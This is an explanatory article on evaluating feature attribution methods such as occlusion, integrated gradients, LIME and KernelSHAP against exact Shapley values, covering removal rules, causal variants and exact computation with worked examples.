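# Testing feature attribution methods against exactly computed Shapley values in small environments

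## Feature attribution, Shapley values and the missing answer key

A feature attribution scores each input of a machine learning model by how much it contributed to one particular output. The inputs, or features, may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the entries in a medical record. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu. The attribution lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge about flu.

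Dozens of methods produce such scores, but for a large neural network nobody has the correct scores to check them against. One way around this is to test the methods on something small, such as a toy model or an agent moving around a grid of a few cells. Researchers can then try every combination of features and calculate each feature's exact contribution, using a definition that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation.

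A model with two features is enough to show the difficulty. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a sickness score that depends on fever and cough. The score is 0 for a patient with neither symptom, 5 for a patient with exactly one, and 2 for a patient with both. It is not obvious how much the fever contributed to the score of 2.

One method is to remove the fever and see how the score changes. It rises from 2 to 5, so the fever gets −3, and by the same reasoning so does the cough. Another method starts from a patient with no symptoms, adds them one at a time, and averages each symptom's effect over the two possible orders. The fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so it gets 1. The cough also gets 1, and the two values sum to the output of 2. The methods give opposite signs, but both are correct because they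 measure different things. Removal measures how this patient's score would change without the fever, while averaging divides the whole score between the symptoms. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit themselves, their answers were much closer to the averaging method, which is Shapley's. This is some evidence about what people find fair when they can read the whole model.

With four possible patients, anyone can write down the whole model and see where the disagreement comes from. This isn't possible for a large network, and conflicts there are common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods, and 21 had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The team then compared six methods. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset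 about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. On an image classifier, the pixel rankings from two gradient-based methods were essentially uncorrelated (0.001), while two methods that score patches of an image instead of single pixels reached a correlation of about 0.90. When the team showed practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know.

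Much of this conflict may be harmless. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that it comes mainly from what the methods measure and less from how well they measure it. They trained a network on data from a known formula, $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, in which $X_2$ averages 2. On average, $X_2$ contributes about 2 when compared with zero and about nothing when compared with its own mean. This is a good reason to report the reference value along with the scores. It helps less with two conflicting heatmaps of a large network, because a method can also approximate its intended quantity poorly, and the heatmaps alone don't show whether that has happened.

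Without an answer key, researchers usually test an attribution method by deleting the features it scores highest and measuring how far the model's output falls. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected that an image with altered pixels may look unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. They could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a bad model or from side effects of altering the data. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective. This may reduce confusion for users, but it doesn't ensure that the explanations are correct, because two methods can agree on a wrong answer.

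### Players, coalitions and the Shapley value

Shapley's definition begins with a game, which consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a characteristic function $v$. The function gives a payoff $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, which can be any subset of the players, from the empty set to all of them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit each day depends on which employees come to work. The employees are the players, the day's profit is $v(S)$, and the problem is how much to pay each employee.

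To compute Shapley values for a model, we treat it as a game in which the features are the players and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a film's rating from its genre, duration and cast. Here $v(\{\text{genre}, \text{cast}\})$ is the rating the model would predict without knowing the duration. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so we have to either substitute a fixed value for the duration or average the predictions over plausible values, and this choice can change the scores.

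When player $i$ joins coalition $S$, the payoff changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the player's marginal contribution. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes over all the coalitions that player $i$ could join:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

If the players enter a room one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ enter before player $i$. The members of $S$ can enter first in $|S|!$ ways, and the players after $i$ can follow in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways, so this happens in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders. The Shapley value is therefore the player's marginal contribution averaged over all orders. The second calculation for the sickness score used this formula with two players and two orders.

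A player's Shapley value can be very different from its share of the resources. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a parliament has 100 seats, with 49 each for parties A and B and 2 for party C, and a motion needs a simple majority. No party can pass a motion alone, but any two can, so $v(S)$ is 0 for the empty coalition and for single parties, and 1 for every larger coalition. In any joining order, only the second party to join changes the value. Party A is second in the orders BAC and CAB, party B in ABC and CBA, and party C in ACB and BCA. Each party is therefore decisive in two of the six orders and has a Shapley value of 1/3, which gives party C as much voting power with 2 seats as the others have with 49. Removing one party at a time from the full coalition would give every party a score of 0, because the other two could still pass the motion.

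Other averages are possible, and the case for this one rests on a theorem. Shapley proved that exactly one rule for dividing the payoff satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the rule hands out the whole payoff and no more.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get the same value.
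- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value in it is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two.
- Nullity: a player who never changes the payoff of any coalition gets zero.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sketch why only one attribution satisfies the axioms. One very simple kind of game assigns 1 to any coalition that contains every member of some group $T$, and 0 to any other coalition. Nullity gives zero to everyone outside $T$, while symmetry and efficiency split the 1 equally among its members. Any game with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines its attributions too. The sickness score, for instance, is 5 times the game for fever alone, plus 5 times the game for cough alone, minus 8 times the game for the pair. The fever's value is therefore 5 minus half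 of 8, which is 1, as before.

Beechey and colleagues mistakenly describe nullity as a consequence of the other three axioms. Splitting every payoff equally among all players satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but it rewards players who contribute nothing. This would be a serious defect in an attribution method, since a feature with no effect on any coalition would still get a share of the credit.

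### The methods under test

Below, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input whose output we want to explain, and $x'$ is a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information and is often all zeros.

Occlusion is the removal method from the sickness example. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output. The score for a single feature $i$ is the output on $x$ minus the output with feature $i$ set to its baseline value.

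Input times gradient multiplies each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, $x_i \cdot \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature went to zero. The method takes little compute, but it is inaccurate where the function has flattened out. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, Sarpong and Commey calculate a score of 0.034, although moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993.

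Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, repairs this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and in the example above the single feature gets the full 0.993.

LIME (Ribeiro et al.) switches off random subsets of features, records the model's outputs, and fits a small linear model to them, giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. Each feature's coefficient in the linear model is its attribution score.

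KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, runs the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights. A coalition $S$ gets the weight $(n-1)/\bigl[\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)\bigr]$, and the fit has to match the model exactly on the empty and the full coalition. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and every coalition included, the coefficients are the Shapley values. LIME's weights are heuristic and do not have this property. In practice KernelSHAP samples a fraction of the coalitions, so its output is an estimate.

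On a linear model, most of these differences disappear. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use the example of a capital forecast, $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. With a zero baseline, occlusion, input times gradient and integrated gradients all credit the first investment with $105,000 and the second with $10,000. These are also the Shapley values, because each investment adds the same amount to every coalition it joins. The plain gradient, which isn't multiplied by the input, ranks the second investment higher because it measures how much an extra dollar in each investment would add, rather than how much of the forecast capital comes from each.

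Once features interact, the methods part. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero for both. The output rises from 0 to 1, and the division of that 1 depends on the method:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Input times gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
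| Shapley value (and KernelSHAP with all coalitions) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, concede that preferring either their method or the Shapley value here "seems somewhat subjective". A test on a model that only adds up its inputs will hardly distinguish these methods.

### Grid worlds, policies and returns

Many of the small environments come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. In a grid world, for example, the agent moves from cell to cell to collect reward. At each step it observes a state, which may consist of just two features, the agent's row and column. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state.

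The return from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Because actions and movements can be random, the useful quantity is usually the expected return, the average of $G_t$ over everything that may happen when the agent starts in a given state and follows its policy. Suppose each move gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. An agent that walks straight to a goal three moves away gets a return of 7, while one whose policy sometimes turns the wrong way has a lower expected return.

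An attribution can divide either the probability of an action or the expected return among the features of a state. When the only players are row and column, there are four coalitions to evaluate, the same number as for the sickness score.

### Comparing a method with exact values

Three scores of agreement recur in these tests:

- Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the method's scores and the correct ones.
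- Pearson correlation measures how nearly the two sets of scores lie on a straight line, from −1 to 1.
- Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so only the order of the features counts.

The correlations and the mean squared error can give very different results. If the correct values are 1, 2 and 3 and a method returns 10, 20 and 30, both correlations are 1 and the mean squared error is 378. Krishna and colleagues had a reason to include Spearman correlation when they compared methods with each other, since 24 of their 25 interviewees thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

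A test with a known answer can also check the size of the scores. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark for models of data that vary in space and time, reports mean absolute error and a measure based on Pearson correlation wherever synthetic data provide a ground truth (the values the test treats as correct). On real data it uses deletion tests instead. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) scores estimators by relative squared error. For an image-classification task, its reference values come from evaluating every coalition. That is infeasible for a game with 50 players, so the reference there is an estimate made from 200,000 evaluations.

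In a model or environment small enough to evaluate every coalition, we can fix the characteristic function, compute the Shapley values exactly, and check whether an attribution method recovers them. A method can miss them because of estimation error or because it has a different target. Its target is the quantity it would return with unlimited computation, and its estimation error is the gap between that target and what it actually returns. If KernelSHAP misses the exact values of the game it samples from, the gap is estimation error, and more samples should shrink it. Occlusion gives each symptom in the sickness score −3 where the Shapley value is 1, a mean squared error of 16. More computation won't reduce this error, because occlusion targets the effect of removing one symptom, and that effect is −3.

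## What makes a Shapley value the true one

Shapley's theorem gives one correct division of the payoff for a given game. To turn a trained model into a game, we have to decide what the players are, which output they divide, and what the model receives in place of an absent feature. Two researchers who make different choices can each evaluate every coalition without error and still give the same feature different values.

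### Players and outputs

The players are usually the model's inputs, but they can include features that the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then added body mass index (BMI) as a fifth player without changing the model, which has no BMI input. BMI got zero credit under one rule for absent features but a share of the credit under another, which made the other four features relatively less important.

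The output being explained is also a choice. So far it has been a single prediction, such as one patient's sickness score, or an agent's action probability or expected return. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses predictive performance over a whole population, so $v(S)$ is the reduction in error from knowing the features in $S$. With squared error, this equals $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S])$, the variance of the best prediction of the outcome $Y$ from those features. Shapley values for a single prediction are often negative, but in this game they never are, because extra information can't make the best possible predictor worse.

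### Three ways to remove a feature

Most of the controversy is about absent features. Let $x_S$ be the explained input's values for the features in $S$, let $\bar S$ be the features outside $S$, and let $X$ be a random input from the data. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three popular removal rules:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

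$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Baseline removal sets each absent feature to its value in a fixed baseline $x'$. It needs only one model run per coalition, but the choice of baseline can change the scores a great deal. In their 2022 review of Shapley algorithms, Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If we swap which gender is coded as 0 and adjust the model to match, every prediction stays the same, but the scores against an all-zeros baseline change because the baseline now represents the other gender. Using the mean as the baseline avoids this problem, but they warn that a neutral baseline may not exist.

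Marginal removal draws the absent features from the data without regard to the known ones, and averages the model's outputs. Some papers call it interventional or off-manifold. It is equivalent to averaging the baseline Shapley values for many baselines drawn from the data.

The draws can still preserve the relationships among the absent features, and whether they do can change the Shapley values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the example $f = x_1 x_2$, with two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), each feature gets 0.25 if absent features are drawn jointly and 0.375 if they are drawn separately. The values differ because they must sum to the output for this input, which is 1, minus the average output, which is 1/2 with joint draws and 1/4 with separate draws.

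Conditional removal draws values for the absent features from inputs that match the known values. It is also called observational or on-manifold removal, where the manifold is the region of input space where real data lie. When all features are independent, the known values carry no information about the absent ones, so conditional removal gives the same result as marginal removal.

Lundberg and Lee helped to create the confusion between marginal and conditional removal. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) points out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations but then assumed independent features to make the calculation practical. KernelSHAP therefore used marginal removal, although their theory described conditional removal.

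### One model, three exact answers

Suppose two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 1 half the time and agree with probability 0.9. The inputs (1, 1) and (0, 0) then have probability 0.45 each, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) have probability 0.05 each. The model is $f = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. We want to explain its output of 1 on the input (1, 1).

The removal rule affects the values of only two coalitions. With nothing known, the baseline (0, 0) gives an output of 0, while the other rules give the average output, 0.5. With only $x_2 = 1$ known, the baseline again gives 0. Marginal removal gives 0.5 because it draws $x_1$ without regard to $x_2$. Conditional removal gives 0.9 because $x_1$ is 1 in 90% of cases where $x_2$ is 1.

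| | Baseline (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v(\emptyset)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v(\{1\})$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The conditional values come from averaging over the two joining orders:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.9)\bigr] = 0.3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.9 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = 0.2$$

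All three columns are exact. The baseline values add up to 1 because they account for the difference from an output of 0, and the others add up to 0.5 because they account for the difference from the average output. The marginal column is an average of baseline results. Half of the possible baselines have $x_1 = 0$ and give (1, 0), and the other half have $x_1 = 1$ and give (0, 0).

The values also depend on the other two choices, which features are players and what quantity they divide. If $x_2$ is not a player, conditional removal gives $x_1$ the whole 0.5 instead of 0.3. If the players divide the variance of the output over the whole population, which is 0.25, then $x_1$ gets 0.17 and $x_2$ gets 0.08.

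A flawless implementation of marginal removal would therefore have a mean squared error of 0.04 on this input when scored against the conditional values, entirely because the targets differ.

### Credit for a feature that the model never reads

Shapley's axioms don't determine whether $x_2$ should get 0.2 or 0. The nullity axiom gives zero to a player who never changes $v$, but under conditional removal $x_2$ does change $v$, because learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. The intuition that $x_2$ should get 0 is about the model, so an axiom about the game doesn't capture it.

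Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal removal on causal grounds. An attribution should measure how the inputs affect an algorithm's output, and the inputs cause that output regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. To find the effect of a known input, we should therefore set it by hand and leave the other inputs at their usual distribution. Setting $x_1$ by hand doesn't make $x_2$ more likely to match it, so the absent features have to come from the marginal distribution. Setting $x_2$ doesn't change the output, so its Shapley value is zero.

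Sundararajan and Najmi reach the same conclusion about unread features by applying their Dummy axiom directly to the model. The axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects $f$. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available features. Conditional removal gave nonzero scores to the other seven. In a fairness audit, such scores could make a model appear to use a protected attribute when it doesn't.

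They also say that conditional removal violates linearity, but their example doesn't establish this because it compares a two-player game with one-player games. If both features are players in every game, the conditional expectation of the sum of two models is the sum of their conditional expectations, and the same is true of their Shapley values. The example is better evidence that Shapley values depend on which features are counted as players.

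Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that marginal removal, like a deletion test, runs the model on inputs unlike anything it was trained on. In the two-feature example, marginal removal pairs $x_2 = 1$ with $x_1 = 0$ half the time, although $x_1 = 0$ in only a tenth of the real cases with $x_2 = 1$. This is harmless when the model is simply $x_1$, but a neural network may behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, and its scores would then depend partly on that behaviour. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels as a dog. If the removal rule blacks out pixels, this tendency can strongly affect the explanation of a real dog photo.

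Frye and colleagues also think that two models with identical outputs on real data should get identical explanations. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Under marginal removal, the average score for sex dropped to zero, while conditional removal gave similar explanations for both networks. This is a problem for an auditor, because a developer could remove the direct use of sex, let the network infer it from other features, and show a score of zero.

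The two principles cannot both hold. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, and consider the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ on the input (1, 1). If features a model doesn't read get zero, then $x_2$ gets zero in $f$ and $x_1$ gets zero in $g$. If the two models must also have the same scores because they agree on every real input, then every score is zero. But each model's scores must add up to 0.5, the difference between its output of 1 and its average output of 0.5. Marginal removal satisfies the first principle, giving (0.5, 0) for $f$ and (0, 0.5) for $g$, while conditional removal satisfies the second, giving (0.25, 0.25) for both.

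Experiments have not resolved this, because they need correct scores to compare against, and choosing those scores usually means assuming one side's view. Janzing and colleagues tested both rules on linear models and took $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct score, where $\alpha_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$. Marginal removal performed better, but this formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model.

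Frye and colleagues created data with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector found these points with perfect accuracy, and the team counted an explanation as correct if those five features got the five largest scores. Marginal removal failed in a quarter of cases when the noise was lowest and in two thirds when it was highest. Conditional removal failed far less often. One reason is that marginal removal mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which creates new outliers during the calculation. This is a good argument for using conditional removal to find what is unusual about a data point. It doesn't show that the marginal scores were wrong about how the detector responds to the mixed inputs.

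Chen, Janizek and colleagues sensibly argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the model's prediction. The team trained a model to predict loan defaults and reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with marginal rankings than with conditional ones. This was almost guaranteed, since in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in output from resetting it to its average, but that is still the kind of change the applicant cares about.

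A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response has a different purpose. The same team used real gene activity data from leukaemia patients to simulate a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they gave some credit to genes that the regression had dropped. But marginal scores did about as well when the team used a regression that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that regression took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

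Researchers still use both rules. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) adopts marginal removal, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional removal standard. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates Shapley values under both on US census data.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) helps sort out the disagreement by distinguishing different meanings of "irrelevant". In the two-feature example, $x_2$ is irrelevant to the function because $f$ never uses it, and irrelevant once $x_1$ is known because it adds no information. But $x_2$ on its own predicts the output correctly 90% of the time, so it is statistically relevant. The paper doesn't treat any one of these meanings as universally correct, and it advises against benchmarking methods against each other unless they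 use the same one.

Conditional removal is also difficult in practice because we rarely know the conditional distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi show that using the training data directly can give all features equal scores, however the model uses them. Continuous measurements are often unique, so knowing any one of them may identify a single row, and every coalition except the empty one then gives the same output. We avoid this problem in a small constructed environment because we can write down the distribution, as in the two-feature example.

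### Colliders and cc-Shapley

If the purpose is to learn about the world, even exact conditional values can mislead. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The measured blood glucose $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten, $C$, on whether the patient has diabetes, $Y$ (1 or 0), and on noise $U$:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

In this example, one breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes, and $C$ and $Y$ are independent. Yet the conditional Shapley values suggest that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely. This happens because a large breakfast can explain a high glucose reading without diabetes. With Martin and Haufe's numbers, the probability of diabetes given a reading of 140 is about 0.94 if $C$ is 60 and less than 0.03 if $C$ is 100.

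Glucose here is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Once we know its value, the causes become statistically related, even if they were independent before. Breakfast is a suppressor, a variable that gives no information about diabetes by itself but helps us interpret the glucose reading. The Shapley formula includes the effect of learning $C$ when $G$ is already known, so breakfast's score includes part of this relationship.

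Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), keeps Shapley's weights but changes the quantity being averaged. For a feature $X_j$ and a coalition $S$, it uses

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)]$$

where $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means that we set the features in $S$ by intervention, which cuts them off from their usual causes. If we set the glucose level ourselves, it no longer carries information about breakfast or diabetes. Learning about breakfast then tells us nothing about diabetes, and $C$ gets a score of zero. Glucose keeps its positive score, including the benefit of being read with breakfast in mind. In a second simulated example, cc-Shapley corrects conditional values that appear to show a high BMI protecting against diabetes.

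Other causal versions disagree on the breakfast example. Do-Shapley gives zero to both features because neither causes diabetes, so it is useless to a doctor interpreting the test. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes averaging only over orders in which causes join before their effects. Martin and Haufe find that a modified version handles the breakfast example but treats intermediate variables inconsistently.

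cc-Shapley is hard to use mainly because it requires the causal graph, which people rarely know outside simulations. Its scores also need not add up to the total or satisfy symmetry. It treats the feature being scored differently from the features in the coalition, so no single characteristic function $v(S)$ produces all the scores. In a simulation with a known graph, we could still calculate cc-Shapley values accurately, but they would not be the Shapley values of a game.

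They also explain the outcome $Y$ rather than a particular model's prediction. A good diabetes model should lower its estimate when a high glucose reading follows a large breakfast, so an explanation of that model should give breakfast a negative score in such a case. But if the question is whether breakfast is associated with diabetes, the score should be zero.

### Choosing the background

Even with marginal removal, we must still choose where the replacement values come from. SHAP software takes a background sample from the user, who often supplies the training data or a random part of it. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that the question being asked should determine the background. If we ask why the model produced $f(x)$ instead of its average prediction $f_0$, we should compare $x$ with real inputs whose predictions are close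 to $f_0$. To explain a loan refusal, we could compare the application with inputs near the decision threshold.

One of Hentschel's examples is the model $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction for the average input (0, 0) is 1. Attributions that use the average input as the baseline would therefore explain a prediction's difference from 1, rather than from the correct value of 2.

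The whole population and the neutral inputs both have an average prediction of 2, but they give different scores when used as backgrounds. For the input (0, 0), both sets of scores must add up to $1 - 2 = -1$. With the whole population as background, $x_1$ gets −1 and $x_2$ gets 0. With Hentschel's neutral inputs, the scores are about −0.44 and −0.56, because inputs with a prediction near 2 tend to have a higher $x_2$ than the population does. Whether this is an improvement is debatable, since $x_2$ is exactly at its population average and many people would expect it to score zero.

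A fixed background has the advantage of giving the same answer each time. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, Hentschel repeatedly drew random backgrounds of 100 images, and two draws agreed on only about 92% of the ten most important pixels. Hentschel's procedure selects the same images each time, which removes this variation. Fixing the background doesn't prevent unrealistic combinations of known and replacement values, and Hentschel treats the choice between marginal and conditional removal as a separate issue.

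The method also needs inputs with roughly average predictions, and small discrete models may not have any. In the two-feature example, the average output is 0.5 but every output is 0 or 1. All the inputs are equally far from the average, so widening the search to include any of them includes the whole population, which is the background for ordinary marginal removal.

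## How exact values are computed and checked

Once we have chosen the players, the output and the removal rule, computing Shapley values is arithmetic. In a small game we can evaluate every coalition. For some larger models, a formula gives the same values much faster, but there is no general shortcut for most neural networks.

### Trying every coalition

Exhaustive enumeration has two steps:

1. Compute $v(S)$ for each of the $2^n$ coalitions, including the empty one and the full one.
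2. For each player $i$, add the weighted values of the coalitions that contain $i$ and subtract the weighted values of those that don't:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,v(S) \;-\; \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,v(S)$$

This is Shapley's formula with the terms regrouped. In the three-party parliament, the winning coalitions that contain party A are AB, AC and ABC, with weights 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The only winning coalition without A is BC, with weight 1/3. Party A therefore gets 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, as before. Each coalition's value enters each player's total once, so a program can update the totals and then discard the value.

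Every extra player doubles the number of coalitions. Computing time also depends on how many times the model has to run for each coalition. Baseline removal needs one run, while marginal removal with a background of 100 inputs needs 100. The times below assume a model that runs a million times per second.

| Players | Coalitions | Baseline removal | Marginal removal, 100 background inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
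| 8 | 256 | 0.0003 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 second | under 2 minutes |
| 36 | 68,719,476,736 | 19 hours | 80 days |

Conditional removal averages the model's output over all the inputs that match the known features. If the features are binary, we can run the model once on each of the $2^n$ possible inputs and store the outputs. Over all choices of known features, the averages still contain $3^n$ terms, because each feature is either known, absent and set to 0, or absent and set to 1. There are 6,561 terms for 8 features and about 3.5 billion for 20.

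The row-and-column grid world takes much less computation, because each of its four coalitions requires averaging over no more states than the grid has cells. If the output is an expected return, we may also have to calculate how much reward the agent would collect separately for each coalition.

### Formulas that replace enumeration

In an additive model, $f(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$, a feature makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition under baseline or marginal removal. One coalition is therefore enough, and the marginal Shapley value is

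$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$$

With 36 features, this takes 36 averages instead of 69 billion coalitions. Linear models are a special case.

Products of features also have a formula. With a baseline of zero, the product stays at zero until the last feature joins. Each feature is equally likely to be last, so they share the output equally. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24 and each feature gets 8. For any other baseline $x'$, imagine that each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. When feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each of the others is already present with probability $t$, which gives

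$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i}\bigl[t\,x_j + (1-t)\,x'_j\bigr]\,dt$$

The integrand is a polynomial in $t$, so we can integrate it exactly. With two features, the first feature's Shapley value is $(x_1 - x'_1)(x_2 + x'_2)/2$. The formula also works for marginal removal if the features are independent and we replace the baseline values with the feature means. Because Shapley values are linear, we can compute them for a sum of products by computing them for each product and adding the results.

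For conditional removal, the convenient case is a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution with known means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The average of the absent features given the known ones is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S] = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S)$$

For a linear model, $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is the output with the absent features set to these averages. Suppose $f = x_1$, both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input is (1, 1). Then $v(\emptyset) = 0$, $v(\{2\}) = 0.8$, and $v(\{1\}) = v(\{1, 2\}) = 1$, so the Shapley values are 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$. The formula removes the need to sample within a coalition, as in the synthetic benchmark XAI-Bench, but we still have to evaluate every coalition. With a nonlinear model we may need sampling as well, because the average output generally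 differs from the output at the average input.

Decision trees allow a larger reduction in computation. A tree tests a series of features and ends at a leaf, which holds the output. TreeSHAP, an algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues developed for trees, uses this structure. Under baseline removal, we can treat each leaf as a small game. Suppose $a$ features on the path to the leaf pass their tests only with the explained input's values, so they must be present for the model to reach it. Another $b$ features pass only with the baseline's values, so they must be absent. If the leaf's output is $c$, each of the $a$ features gets $c\,(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$ and each of the $b$ features gets $-c\,a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$. If a feature fails with both values, the leaf is unreachable and contributes nothing.

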